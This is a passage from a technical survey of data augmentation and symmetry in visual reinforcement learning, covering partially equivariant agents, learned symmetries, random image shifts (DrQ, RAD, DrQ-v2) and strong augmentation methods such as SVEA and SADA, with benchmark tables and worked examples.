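Yu and colleagues could have made the whole policy equivariant, as Nie and colleagues did for another humanoid. They chose not to because strict symmetry may slow down the search for a gait. When the robot stands with its feet together, its posture is its own mirror image, so an equivariant policy must send matching commands to both legs on average. To start walking, however, the robot has to lift one foot first, though random variation or a slight lean can break the symmetry. The argument is reasonable, but the SSR experiments do not settle it because they do not include a strictly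 equivariant policy. The real robot did walk 1.3 km through an industrial park in 40 minutes without a misstep.

### Symmetries that hold only in places

A single obstacle can break a symmetry locally. If quarter turns of a grid map four steps onto one another and an obstacle blocks one of them, a strictly equivariant agent must still treat all four alike. In effect, it learns that each step succeeds three times out of four, so it overestimates the blocked step and underestimates the others. These errors then spread through its learning targets to the states that lead there.

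Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, work out how large the damage can be. They compare the real task with a symmetric version made by averaging the rewards and transitions over each orbit. Let ε_R be the difference in expected reward for a state-action pair, and ε_P the difference in transition probabilities. For the blocked step, ε_P is 0.75, since the averaged task lets it succeed with that probability and the real one never does. One round of updating can introduce an error of at most

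δ = ε_R + 2γ · V_max · ε_P

where V_max is the largest possible value. The optimal Q-values of the two tasks then differ by no more than the largest δ divided by 1 − γ.

Chang and colleagues reduce the error with a gate, λ, that is 0 where the agent should use the symmetry and 1 where it should not. The limit becomes

largest value of (1 − λ) · δ, divided by (1 − γ)

If the gate is 1 wherever the symmetry fails, the limit is zero. In the example, the gate has to be 1 for all four steps, because the averaged task is wrong about the three free steps too. The formula is little use for predicting actual losses. With a largest reward of 10 and a discount factor of 0.9, V_max is 100, but the single obstacle gives a limit of 1,350.

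The agent has equivariant and unconstrained versions of both its critic and its policy, and gates choose between them. To learn where the symmetry fails, the agent also trains two networks to predict what happens next, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Their predictions should agree where the symmetry holds, but where it fails the equivariant network can predict only the average over the orbit. Unusually large disagreements therefore mark where the agent should stop relying on the symmetry.

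In a grid without obstacles, the gated agent matched a strictly equivariant one. As Chang and colleagues added obstacles, the strict agent's performance fell fastest and the gated agent kept the highest returns. Results on simulated robots depended on how closely the symmetry held. The strict agent finished slightly ahead in Swimmer, where the symmetry is nearly exact. When a UR5e arm had to reach targets with its hand at a given angle, collisions and joint limits broke the symmetry, and the strict agent became unstable or collapsed while the gated agent kept learning.

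The extra networks make training slower. The method also helps little when a symmetry fails almost everywhere, as when gravity makes up different from down, because the gate stays open and the agent learns as usual.

### Learning the transformation from data

Sometimes a task has a symmetry, but nobody can write down how it changes the robot's input. Rotating a drawer on a table is simple in the physical world, but if the camera views the table at an angle, the drawer changes shape in the image, shows different sides and may hide other objects. Rotating the image therefore gives the wrong result.

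*MIRROR* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) learns the transformation from recorded transitions. One network transforms an action and the pictures before and after it, leaving the reward unchanged. A second network is trained to distinguish the transformed records from real ones, while the first is trained to make them indistinguishable. Further penalties discourage the first network from changing nothing and require the transformations to combine properly, so that two quarter turns have the same effect as one half turn.

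A rule can pass simpler checks without meeting the requirement that two rotations in a row have the same effect as the single rotation they add up to. For example, suppose a rule adds the sine of the rotation angle to a number. Rotating by zero changes nothing, and rotating back always undoes the change. But two quarter turns add 2 to the number, while one half turn adds 0, even though both are the same rotation.

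Liu and colleagues used the result to train a simulated arm by imitation. The program makes 16 transformed versions of each picture, predicts an action for each version, undoes the transformation on each action, and averages the actions. The table gives the success rates.

| Task | Ordinary imitation | Hand-designed symmetry | Learned symmetry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a drawer | 71.4% | 64.7% | 71.7% |
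| Closing a drawer | 88.1% | 86.4% | 89.8% |
| Dropping a cube | 80.6% | 80.9% | 90.3% |
| Lifting a hammer | 81.8% | 85.1% | 88.7% |
| Average | 80.5% | 79.3% | 85.1% |

Most of the gain came from the cube and hammer tasks, and the differences on the drawer tasks are within the variation between training runs. The hand-designed symmetry helped somewhat on the hammer task but lowered the score for opening the drawer by nearly seven points, which brought its average below that of ordinary imitation.

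Learning a symmetry can also make results worse. Liu and colleagues adapted two earlier symmetry-discovery methods to the same tasks, and these lowered the average to about 71%. Neither method penalised transformations that combined badly. Their results got worse overall as the program averaged over more transformations, while MIRROR's improved.

MIRROR still needs someone to specify the symmetry group in advance, here rotations in the plane of the table. It also needs varied data. If the drawer faces the same way in every recording, there are no real examples of a turned drawer for the transformed pictures to match, and the network may learn to change nothing.

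## Why does shifting images by a few pixels speed up learning?

Moving a camera image by a few pixels is much simpler than mirroring a robot's experience, because the recorded action stays the same. In 2020 two research groups found that this change alone raised a standard algorithm's scores about fourfold. In the benchmark both groups used, the camera follows the agent, so learning to ignore small shifts should be of little use there, even though it is the obvious explanation for the improvement.

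### Learning from pixels around 2019

The benchmark is the DeepMind Control Suite, a set of simulated bodies that have to balance, reach, walk or run. An episode usually lasts 1,000 steps with a reward of at most 1 per step, so the highest possible score is 1,000. An agent can read the body's joint positions and speeds directly, which for a two-legged walker means 18 numbers. An agent that learns from images receives three colour frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 63,504 numbers.

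In 2019 this difference was severe. *Reinforcement Learning with Augmented Data* (Laskin, Lee and colleagues, 2020) compiles results in which soft actor-critic (SAC) scored 948 on the walking task after 500,000 steps when given joint readings, but 42 when given images. Its score from images had been higher after 100,000 steps, at 127.

An image-based agent has an *encoder*, a convolutional network that compresses the image before the critic and the policy use it. In plain SAC, the encoder learns only from the critic's errors, and the critic's learning targets contain its own estimates, which are nearly useless at first. The training data also lack variety, because many frames from a few hundred episodes look almost alike. Kostrikov and colleagues trained SAC with five encoders of 220,000 to 2.4 million parameters, and the larger ones did worse, which is a sign of overfitting.

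Researchers had tried to help the encoder by also training it on a second task, such as reconstructing the image or predicting the next one. *CURL* (2020) cut random 84 × 84 crops out of 100 × 100 frames and trained the encoder to give matching codes to crops of the same frames. This worked well, but it was unclear whether the improvement came from the extra task or the cropping.

### The shift itself

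Kostrikov and colleagues' random shift pads an 84 × 84 image to 92 × 92, then crops a random 84 × 84 window from it. The window's top-left corner can be 0 to 8 pixels from the left edge and 0 to 8 from the top, which gives 81 possible windows. The window at (4, 4) is the original image. The window at (1, 6) moves the scene three pixels right and two pixels up, and copies of the border pixels fill the gap.

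The program picks a new random shift each time it takes an image from the replay buffer, so the agent trains on the same frame in different positions. The program does not shift the images the agent sees while acting.

### RAD: the same algorithm on altered images

Laskin and colleagues, some of whom had also worked on CURL, dropped the extra training task and simply trained SAC on altered images. They called this RAD. For most tasks they used a close relative of the random shift, which places the whole 100 × 100 frame at a random position inside a black 108 × 108 frame. Kostrikov and colleagues developed DrQ independently at the same time. After 100,000 steps the scores were:

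| Task | SAC from images | CURL | RAD | DrQ | SAC from joint readings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finger, spin | 224 | 767 | 856 | 901 | 811 |
| Cartpole, swing up | 200 | 582 | 828 | 759 | 835 |
| Reacher, easy | 136 | 538 | 826 | 601 | 746 |
| Cheetah, run | 130 | 299 | 447 | 344 | 616 |
| Walker, walk | 127 | 403 | 504 | 612 | 891 |
| Ball in cup, catch | 97 | 769 | 840 | 913 | 746 |
| Average | 152 | 560 | 717 | 688 | 774 |

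The DrQ column comes from a different paper, and on the reacher task the standard deviation between runs exceeds 200 points for both methods, so the table can't be used to rank RAD against DrQ. Both differ from plain SAC by far too much for chance to explain. After 500,000 steps, RAD averaged 898 on these tasks, almost the same as SAC with joint readings, which averaged 902.

Laskin and colleagues tested ten image changes in RAD, including colour changes, rotations, flips and blacked-out patches. On the walking task, they tried six common ones singly and in pairs. Most improved on plain SAC, but cropping alone was best by a large margin, and adding a second change to the crop made results worse. Kostrikov and colleagues also found that shifts worked better than flips, small rotations, blacked-out patches or brightness changes.

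A crop both moves the scene and hides its edges. Laskin and colleagues tested these effects separately and found that moving the full picture without hiding any of it gave most of the gain, while hiding the edges alone had little effect. On the cartpole and cheetah tasks, even shifting the picture within a frame two pixels larger, which allows nine positions, clearly beat no augmentation.

They also altered joint readings, where the harm from an augmentation is easier to see. Multiplying all the readings by one random factor raised SAC's score on a running task from 4,036 to 4,554, but this could be luck, given four runs and a standard deviation of 1,209. Adding random noise to each reading lowered the running score to 2,222 and cut the score on a hopping task from 2,021 to 19. Unlike noise, a common factor preserves the signs of the readings and their proportions to one another.

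### One update in DrQ

DrQ adds averaging to the random shift. Since a small shift should not change any Q-value, the program can shift the next picture K times and average the results in the learning target. It can then shift the current picture M times and train every version towards that target:

y = r + γ · (1/K) Σ Q(f(s′, ν′ₖ), a′ₖ)

loss = (1/M) Σ (Q(f(s, νₘ), a) − y)²

The first sum runs over k from 1 to K and the second over m from 1 to M. f(s, ν) is the picture s shifted by ν. The action a comes from the record, and a′ₖ is the action the current policy picks for the k-th shifted version of the next picture.

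Suppose K and M are both 2, the recorded reward is 1 and the discount factor is 0.99. The program draws two shifts of the next picture, and a slowly updated copy of the critic values them at 50 and 54. Their average is 52, so the target is 1 + 0.99 × 52 = 52.48. The program then draws two shifts of the current picture, for which the critic estimates 49 and 51. The squared errors are 12.11 and 2.19, and the loss is their average, 7.15. Reducing it raises both estimates, the lower one more, which also brings them closer together. (SAC's actual target includes a bonus for varied actions and takes the lower of two critics' estimates.)

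With a single shift, the target would have been either 50.50 or 54.46, depending on the draw. Averaging removes some of that variation. In Kostrikov and colleagues' experiments, larger values of K and M generally helped, mostly on harder tasks such as the running cheetah, but they set both to 2 to save computation. With K and M equal to 1, DrQ is essentially RAD, whose scores are about as good, so the shift itself evidently provides most of the benefit.

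### DrQ-v2 and the humanoid

Yarats, Fergus and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Visual Continuous Control*, introduced DrQ-v2, which went back to one shift of each picture. It slightly blurs the shifted image by averaging neighbouring pixels, which they found gave a further boost. The larger changes were to the learning algorithm. They replaced SAC with an older method, DDPG, which explored better on hard tasks, and they gradually reduced the randomness of its actions. They enlarged the replay buffer from 100,000 to a million entries. They also used three real rewards in each learning target before relying on the critic:

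y = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³Q

DrQ-v2 was the first agent without a learned model of its environment to make the suite's humanoid walk from images alone. It took about 30 million steps and 86 hours on one graphics card. DreamerV2, which learns such a model, had already done it in about the same number of steps but took 340 hours.

*Learning Better with Less* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compared average scores on 12 of the harder tasks after 1.5 million frames. SAC scored 52, DrQ 281 and DrQ-v2 548. Shifts alone were therefore not enough for these tasks, and much of the progress after 2020 came from other changes to the algorithm.

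### What the critic overfits to

With random shifts, Kostrikov and colleagues' five encoders performed about equally well despite their different sizes. Shifts also let the agent train more on the same data. Making four updates per step instead of one worsened overfitting on some tasks without shifts, but improved the results of DrQ, which uses them. So shifts reduce overfitting, but it is not immediately clear what the agent could be overfitting to, since it is tested in the environment where it trained.

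Cetin, Ball and colleagues (2022) argue in *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* that the critic overfits to its own early guesses. They first showed that the benefit of shifting images did not come from a lasting invariance. They trained DrQ-v2 on the running cheetah and switched the shifts off after 500,000 steps. Performance did not suffer and even seemed to improve slightly, whereas agents trained without shifts from the start made no consistent progress.

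They then collected 15,000 transitions from a cheetah that moved at random, trained a critic on this fixed set, and trained a policy to follow the critic. The best episode in the data scored only 10.8. Shifts mattered only while the critic was learning:

| How the critic learned | Score of the resulting policy |
|---|---|
| Shifted images | 86.5 |
| Unshifted images | 9.2 |
| Unshifted images, rewards rescaled | 38.6 |
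| Unshifted images, ten real rewards in each target | 36.5 |
| Unshifted images, random encoder that never changes | 43.6 |
| Unshifted images, fixed encoder from a run with shifts | 77.6 |
| Joint readings | 79.1 |

The critic trained without shifts had a lower training error (0.0021) than the critic trained with them (0.021). Its estimates matched its own learning targets almost perfectly from the start, but they matched the rewards that followed less well than the other critic's estimates did. Most of the early rewards were zero or tiny, so the targets consisted largely of the network's random initial outputs, which a flexible encoder could fit in detail. Cetin and colleagues conclude that this problem occurs only when three conditions are present together: the encoder learns only from the critic's targets, nothing constrains the encoder, and early rewards are weak. The table supports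 this, since relaxing any of the conditions they tested raised the score.

### Smoother features

A convolutional encoder applies the same filters across the whole image and produces a grid of features. Training computes a gradient for each position in the grid, which indicates how the feature there should change to reduce the error. Cetin and colleagues found that without shifts, these gradients varied erratically from one position to the next and the features became just as uneven. These features were on average 2.85 times as sensitive to small changes in the image as those trained with shifts.

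Suppose the gradients at four neighbouring places are 3, −1, 3 and −1. They consist of a steady part, 1, and a part that alternates between 2 and −2. A random shift acts roughly like moving each gradient to a nearby place. Over many samples, the alternating part cancels out and the steady part remains. Features that matter for the task, such as a leg, tend to extend over several pixels and survive this smoothing.

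If this explanation is right, smoothing the gradients directly should work without any shifted images. Cetin and colleagues tested this with A-LIX, a method that randomly blends each feature with its neighbours and reduces the blending as the gradients become steadier. It beat DrQ-v2 overall on 15 tasks. In the comparison by Ma, Zhang and colleagues, A-LIX averaged 586 against DrQ-v2's 548, but it scored only 546 on an easy finger-turning task where DrQ-v2 scored 854. The A-LIX experiment is good evidence that smoothing is one way to get the benefit of shifting, but it does not rule out other effects of shifts.

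### Keeping the ability to learn

Shifts probably also help preserve a network's *plasticity*, its ability to keep learning from new data, which it can lose after training for a while on changing targets. Ma, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Plasticity in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, tested this by periodically resetting the last layers of DrQ-v2's networks to random values, a known remedy for lost plasticity. Resets helped a great deal when the agent trained without shifts. With shifts, they helped only slightly and sometimes did harm, as one would expect if little plasticity had been lost. Shifts alone also worked better than resets alone.

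In another test, the agent performed 100,000 updates on its first 2,000 transitions. This badly damaged later learning without image shifts but did much less harm with them.

To locate the problem, researchers measured the fraction of active units in each network. Without shifts, this fraction fell much lower in the critic, but it was similar with or without shifts in the encoder and the policy. Shifts still clearly improved learning when the agent used a frozen encoder that had already learned to recognise photographs. Smoother gradients cannot explain that result, because a frozen encoder does not learn from gradients.

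This seems to conflict with Cetin and colleagues' table, where freezing a good encoder removed most of the problem. Two differences between the experiments could explain this. Cetin and colleagues' encoder came from an agent that had already trained with shifts on the same task, whereas the other encoder was trained on photographs and so was less suited to a simulated cheetah. Their data also never changed, whereas an agent that keeps collecting data has to keep revising its critic. Most likely, shifts protect both the encoder and the layers after it, and which effect matters more depends on the set-up.

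The two papers agree on timing. Ma, Li and colleagues could stop shifting images without any loss once the critic had recovered from its early decline. Introducing shifts only after a long period of training without them did not help the agent recover. The critic's targets are least accurate and change most early in training, so that is when the damage happens.

The number of active units in the critic can help decide how often an agent should reuse its data. On a task with a running four-legged robot, DrQ-v2 scored 579 with one update for every two steps but only 417 with two updates per step, even though it trained on shifted images. Starting at the lower rate and switching to the higher one after the number of active units had recovered gave a score of 784.

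### How strong and how varied a change should be

Ma, Zhang and colleagues found that learning deteriorated steeply as they made image changes harder, and that beyond some point augmentation was worse than none. They measured the "hardness" of a change by taking an agent trained on normal images and dividing its normal score by its score on altered ones, so an agent that falls from 800 to 400 gives a hardness of 2. If shifts mainly stabilise training, this result is unexpected, because stronger changes might be expected to stabilise it more.

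Variety had mixed effects:

- More freedom in where the picture could move helped consistently at a given hardness.
- Varying the strength of the change helped up to a point, but a wide range includes some very hard images.
- Combining different types of change, by any of three methods common in image recognition, never beat the better type on its own.

The random shift fits these results well because it has 81 possible positions and hardly changes what the image shows. Its one drawback is that it cuts off the edges, so Ma, Zhang and colleagues designed an alternative that pads each side by a random amount and shrinks the result back to the original size. Their method averaged 589 on the 12 control tasks, against 548 for shifts. Alternating between the two every 100,000 steps gave 655, which suggests that using more than one type of augmentation can help if the data do not change too often.

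They also trained agents to drive in CARLA, a driving simulator, where things near the edge of the picture can matter. After 200,000 steps, the average scores were 93 without augmentation, 218 with shifts, 228 with padding and shrinking, and 270 with alternation. So shifts can help even when the benchmark doesn't keep the agent in the middle of the picture.

### Pixel-based agents in 2026

Some agents do well without shifts because their encoders have another training signal. DreamerV3, introduced in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings. It builds a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen next, and trains its policy on predicted sequences. As *MuDreamer* (2024) explains, the model also has to reconstruct each picture from its internal state. This gives the encoder a detailed signal from the first step,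 before the critic's estimates are reliable, and so removes one of Cetin and colleagues' three conditions. *R2-Dreamer* (2026) describes a world model that uses neither reconstruction nor augmentation. World models can also be combined with shifts, as in *Dream to Generalize* (2025), whose agent uses random shifts while training its encoder and world model.

A world model does not guarantee better scores either. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) reports results after a million steps on some of the suite's hardest tasks. DreamerV3 scored 121 on swinging up a two-link pendulum, below DrQ-v2's 168, and 61 on making a simulated dog stand, above DrQ-v2's 43. The paper's own agent, which uses a predictive model to help learn its features, scored 324 and 700 on the same tasks.

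Image shifts remain standard for agents without a world model. *Autonomous Diffractometry Enabled by Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained agents to operate a diffractometer, an instrument for studying crystals, and tested SAC and DrM, a descendant of DrQ-v2, with and without shifts. Shifts significantly improved both algorithms.

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *V-Simba*, call DrQ-v2 the de facto standard for learning from images, but they found that its network trains badly even with shifts. Many of its units were inactive on the standing-dog task. This limits Ma, Li and colleagues' finding that shifts preserve plasticity, since shifts may be enough for the cheetah task but not for the dog task. Kim and colleagues kept data augmentation and redesigned the network, mainly by normalising the signals between layers and limiting the growth of the weights. Their agent clearly outperformed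 DrQ-v2 across 29 tasks using the same settings throughout, and trained slightly faster. Their main ablation removes the new components one at a time but always keeps the augmentation, so it remains unclear how much a network this stable still gains from shifted images.

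## How can agents learn to ignore colours, textures and backgrounds?

Shifting an image by a few pixels leaves its colours and textures unchanged, so it doesn't teach an agent to ignore a repainted wall or a moving background. That takes strong augmentation, which can make Q-learning fail. Researchers have therefore studied where in the algorithm to use altered images and, more recently, which parts of each image to alter.

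### Colour jitter, random convolution and random overlay

*Colour jitter* randomly changes a picture's hue, saturation, brightness and contrast. A blue floor may turn green or grey, while shapes and textures stay much the same.

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed *random convolution* for reinforcement learning in 2019. It passes the picture through one convolutional layer with random weights. With some weights, the new red value might depend mostly on the old green one, which would turn a green floor red. The same weights apply across the picture, so an area of one colour generally comes out as a single colour. In *Task-Relevant Representation Decoupling for Visual Reinforcement Learning Generalization*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) write that random convolution keeps overall shapes but blurs textures.

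*Random overlay* blends the picture with an unrelated photograph, often in equal parts:

altered image = (1 − α) · original + α · photograph

With α = 0.5, a pixel on a robot's leg with a brightness of 200 becomes 130 if the photograph has a brightness of 60 at that point. The robot stays visible, like an object behind a reflection in a window. The photographs usually come from Places, a dataset of ten million scene photographs, which provides far more variety than a random filter.

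None of the three is safe in a task where colours matter, such as the one with the red and green doors.

### Why altered images disturb the learning targets

Suppose a critic has learned mostly from clean images. It values the next state at 10 when the image is clean but at 6 when a photograph covers the image. With no reward and a discount factor of 0.99, the learning target is either 9.9 or 5.94, depending on which version the program samples, although the robot did the same thing with the same result. If half the samples are altered, the estimate for the current state moves towards 7.92. Using that estimate, the target for the previous state becomes 7.84 instead of 9.80.

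In *Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning with ConvNets and Vision Transformers under Data Augmentation*, Hansen, Su and Wang (2021) compared the critic's value estimates for the same images before and after various changes. They used fully trained DrQ agents, which had seen only small random shifts. Random convolution and random overlay altered the estimates a great deal. Shifts altered them slightly, even though the agents had trained on shifts throughout.

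Q-learning programs usually compute targets with a slowly updated copy of the critic to keep the targets steady. Randomly altering the next image makes the targets less steady. The policy also chooses the next action from the altered image, and it may choose badly, adding further error to the target.

Hansen and colleagues identified another problem, which they call over-regularisation. If the critic cannot fit the altered pictures well, its large errors on them dominate the training signal, and its estimates for clean pictures get worse too. DrQ's averaging over several altered copies helps, but it needed about six times as much computing time to match Hansen and colleagues' method.

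### Clean targets in SODA and SVEA

SODA, an earlier method by Hansen and Wang, trains the critic and the policy only on ordinary images and uses strongly altered images in a separate task. In that task, the encoder turns an altered image into a code, a slowly updated copy of the encoder does the same for the original, and training pulls the first code towards the second. The policy uses the same encoder, so it should become less sensitive to the alterations without training on them directly, though this requires an extra training task.

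SVEA, the 2021 method, drops the extra task and lets the critic learn from altered pictures, but never lets them into the target:

y = r + γ · max Q′(s′, a′)

loss = α · (Q(s, a) − y)² + β · (Q(f(s, ν), a) − y)²

Q′ is the slowly updated copy of the critic, f(s, ν) is the altered version of the current picture, and α and β are weights, normally both 0.5. In the example above, the target is now always 9.9. If the critic estimates 9.5 for the clean picture and 6 for the altered one, the squared errors are 0.16 and 15.21, and the loss is 7.69. Nearly all of the loss comes from the altered picture, so training raises that picture's estimate towards the target.

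The policy trains only on clean images and shares the critic's encoder, as in SODA. Hansen and colleagues apply random shifts to every image, including the clean ones, and count only stronger changes as augmentation.

Across six types of alteration and five control tasks, SVEA learned faster than DrQ with the same alteration in 27 of the 30 combinations. Removing either the clean targets or the mixture of clean and altered pictures made SVEA's results worse.

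Hansen and colleagues trained agents to push a cube to a mark with a simulated robot arm, then tested them in 25 scenes with new colours, lighting, backgrounds and camera positions. DrQ succeeded in 76% of attempts in the training scene and 26% in the new ones. Naively adding random convolution to DrQ cut these figures to 13% and 12%, so the agent had barely learned the task. SVEA with random convolution reached 72% and 48%. In an easier reaching task, the naively augmented agent did better in the new scenes (77%) than in the training scene (59%), probably because it had trained only on altered images.

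### The choice of alteration matters more than the choice of algorithm

The DMControl Generalization Benchmark, which Hansen and Wang published with SODA, uses tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite. An agent trains in one fixed environment, usually for 500,000 steps, and then performs the same task, without further training, in environments that look different. One test randomises the colours of the body, floor and background. Others put natural videos behind the robot, in an easy and a hard version.

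These are average scores over five tasks, out of 1,000, from the results that Hansen and colleagues report for each task:

| Method and alteration | New colours | Video background, easy |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, shifts only | 603 | 578 |
| SODA, random convolution | 850 | 583 |
| SODA, random overlay | 826 | 810 |
| SVEA, random convolution | 895 | 687 |
| SVEA, random overlay | 889 | 848 |

Overlay and convolution did about equally well on new colours. On videos, SVEA scored 161 points more with overlay than with convolution, and SODA scored 227 points more. SODA with convolution was hardly better on videos than DrQ, which had trained without strong alterations. When both used overlay, SVEA and SODA differed by only 38 points.

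A random filter recolours the objects already in the scene but never adds any, so the agent does not learn to ignore a passing car. Adding a photograph introduces edges, textures and objects in arbitrary places, much as a video does. The benchmark therefore rewards designers who guess what the test will look like, and a high score is weak evidence that the agent can handle other kinds of change.

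Mixing the two alterations makes it less important to guess the right one. Wang and colleagues chose between convolution and overlay with equal probability for each batch. On the hard videos, this raised SVEA's score from 335 to 650 for spinning a small object with a robotic finger, and from 393 to 592 for swinging up a pole on a cart. Ma, Zhang and colleagues had found no benefit from such combinations, but they measured performance in the training environment, where an agent doesn't need to handle a wider range of appearances.

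The type of encoder also affects how much augmentation helps. When Hansen and colleagues replaced the convolutional encoder with a vision transformer, which splits the image into patches and learns how they relate, DrQ overfitted badly and scored 94 on the walking task with new colours, while SVEA with a transformer scored 877.

### Tilted and displaced cameras

SVEA works poorly when the augmentation moves things in the image. Almuzairee, Hansen and Christensen (2024), in *A Recipe for Unbounded Data Augmentation in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, attribute this to the shared encoder. SVEA's policy never trains on augmented images, so it works on them only if the encoder gives them the same encoding as the originals. An encoder can learn to do this for colour changes, but rotating the image also rotates a convolutional encoder's grid of features, so the policy receives an encoding unlike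 any it has trained on.

Sharing an encoder with the critic may not be enough to make the policy ignore colours either. SVEA's loss measures only the error in the critic's final estimate, so it is low if the critic's later layers correct for a change of colour. The policy does not use those layers, so it does not benefit from the correction.

Almuzairee and colleagues' method, SADA, therefore trains the policy on altered pictures too. The critic that judges the policy's action still looks at the clean one:

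policy loss = −½ · [Q(s, π(s)) + Q(s, π(f(s, ν)))]

In SADA, for example, the policy may receive an image of a walking robot rotated by 90 degrees and propose a joint movement. The critic estimates how good that movement would be from the upright image, so the policy gets a reliable estimate even when its own input is rotated. SADA trains the critic as SVEA does, on both images, with targets computed from the unaltered image.

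Rotating a robot's camera image is equivalent to tilting the camera, which does not change which joint the robot should bend. The action therefore stays the same, whereas rotating a Go board requires rotating the move too. The agent does have to work out from the picture which way is up.

To test this, Almuzairee and colleagues extended the benchmark to DMC-GB2, which has 12 test settings. Six change the geometry of the image, through rotations, shifts or both, and six change its appearance, through colours, videos or both. Each combination has an easy and a hard version. Agents trained for a million steps on each of six tasks, with an alteration drawn at random from six types for every image. The scores are averages over all tasks and five training runs:

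| Method | Rotations and shifts | Colours and videos |
|---|---|---|
| DrQ, no strong alterations | 184 | 322 |
| DrQ, alterations everywhere | 217 | 246 |
| SVEA | 232 | 527 |
| SADA, policy only | 655 | 432 |
| SADA | 690 | 658 |

Training only the policy on altered pictures gave most of the gain on rotations and shifts, but the critic also had to train on altered pictures for the agent to cope with colours and videos. The targets had to be computed from unaltered pictures. When Almuzairee and colleagues altered these too, SADA's overall average fell from 674 to 335.

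SADA's agents had trained on rotations of up to 180 degrees and shifts of up to 16 pixels, so they had already seen the kinds of change used in the geometric tests. The comparison with SVEA is still fair, since both trained on the same alterations. Strong augmentation can also lower scores when the change at test time is small. On the running cheetah task with mildly altered colours, DrQ, which trained without strong augmentation, scored 341, while SADA scored 252.

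### Sparing the important pixels

An overlay covers both the robot and the wall behind it, so it can hide the position of a leg as well as the colour of the bricks. Task-aware methods try to find the pixels that matter to the task and protect them from the augmentation.

TLDA (task-aware Lipschitz data augmentation) identifies pixels with a large Lipschitz constant, meaning that a small change to them can greatly change the agent's output. It alters only the other pixels. SGQN (saliency-guided Q-networks) uses a saliency map, which shows how strongly each pixel influences the critic's estimate, to train the agent to rely on the most influential pixels and disregard the others.

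In the results Wang and colleagues collected, SGQN averaged 748 on the hard videos, compared with 470 for SVEA with overlay and 389 for TLDA. With new colours, SVEA scored 889, TLDA 867 and SGQN 845. Knowing where the robot is helps against a distracting background, but helps less when the robot itself changes colour.

These methods are partly circular because the agent's own networks determine which pixels count as important. If a critic has wrongly learned to rely on a lamp in the corner, a program that protects important pixels will leave the lamp unaltered in the images the agent sees. Early in training, the map of important pixels is close to meaningless.

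### New backgrounds and separate treatment for the robot

Lee and Hwang (2025), in *Diffusion Guided Adaptive Augmentation for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning*, replace the fixed collection of photographs with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images from random noise. Their method, DGA², uses a saliency map S, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, to blend a generated picture d into the original s:

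altered image = S · s + (1 − S) · d

The program raises the saliency values to the power of 0.3, which protects moderately important pixels too. A pixel with a tenth of the maximum influence then has a value of about 0.5, so it keeps about half of its original colour. Augmentation starts only after 100,000 training steps, when the map has become more reliable.

The background changes at a pace set by the agent's progress. If its score on an episode does not improve, the next background stays the same. If it does, the program mixes new noise z into the noise x that produced the current background:

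new noise = (x + v · z) / √(v² + 1)

v = 12 · (current score − previous score) / (best score − previous score)

An agent whose score improves from 400 to 450, with a best score of 600, gets v = 3. The new noise is then 0.32x + 0.95z, which gives a very different background. An episode's score also depends on luck, so some of these changes will follow a lucky episode rather than real learning.

On the hard videos, SVEA averaged 157 without any strong alteration, 510 with ordinary random overlay and 705 with DGA². DGA²'s generated backgrounds and mask therefore raised the score by 349% over SVEA without strong alteration, but by 38% over random overlay, a standard method that takes little compute. With new colours, the difference between DGA² and random overlay was only 930 to 906. Each result comes from three training runs.

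*PQDA* (Zhou, Wu and Tan, 2026) augments the robot and the background separately. The method keeps a statistical model of the background colours at each pixel and marks a pixel as foreground if its current colour is unlikely under that model. It computes this foreground mask once for each image and stores it, so the mask does not depend on what the critic has learned. It then applies colour jitter to the foreground and replaces the background with a photograph.

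PQDA also penalises disagreement between the critic's estimates for the two versions of a picture:

penalty = (Q(s, a) − Q(f(s, ν), a′))²

Here a is the recorded action and a′ is the action the current policy would choose for the altered picture. Zhou and colleagues use a′ because recorded actions may come from a much older policy. As written, however, the penalty compares the values of two different actions. If the recorded action was a mistake worth 5 and the policy would now choose one worth 9, their values should differ, but the penalty pulls them together. The limit Zhou and colleagues prove on the disagreement makes sense if both actions come from the current policy.

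Recolouring the robot during training evidently helps most when the test recolours it too. With new colours, PQDA averaged 821 over five tasks, against 697 for SMG, the strongest earlier method in the comparison, which also separates the robot from its surroundings. On the hard videos, the two were nearly level, at 754 for PQDA and 749 for SMG, and PQDA was well behind on the running cheetah, with 185 against SMG's 303.

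Wang and colleagues' method, T2RD, separates the relevant from the irrelevant in the encoder's code instead of in the picture. The encoder produces 100 numbers for content and 100 for style, and the policy receives only the content. Three training goals keep them apart:

- The content must be the same for a picture and its altered copy.
- The content of the altered copy and the style of the original, taken together, must be enough to reconstruct the original's full code.
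- The content of the altered copy and the action must predict the content of the next clean picture.

Reconstruction discourages the encoder from mixing style into the content, because the altered copy's style would conflict with the original's. The prediction goal is meant to remove things like shadows, which might count as content but don't help control the robot.

T2RD had the best score in 9 of 15 combinations of task and test setting. It averaged 924 with new colours, above SVEA's 889. On the hard videos it averaged 703, below the 748 of SGQN, a method from 2022. Much of T2RD's performance also comes from mixing alterations. On the finger task with hard videos, it scored 227 with convolution alone, 464 with overlay alone and 833 with both. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the separation may fail where style carries information, as when a robot must recognise terrain by its texture.

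It is hard to say which of these methods is best, because scores for the same method vary widely between papers. SVEA with random overlay scored 335 on the finger task with hard videos in Wang and colleagues' table, 353 in Zhou and colleagues' and 660 in Lee and Hwang's. That spread exceeds most differences between new methods, so only comparisons within a single paper mean much.

### Vision-language models and distorted images

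Vision-language models take pictures and text as input and answer in text. Developers often train them by reinforcement learning on questions with checkable answers, such as geometry problems with a diagram. A common algorithm is GRPO, a variant of PPO that has no critic. The model writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer gets a reward of 1 if right and 0 if wrong. An answer's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation.

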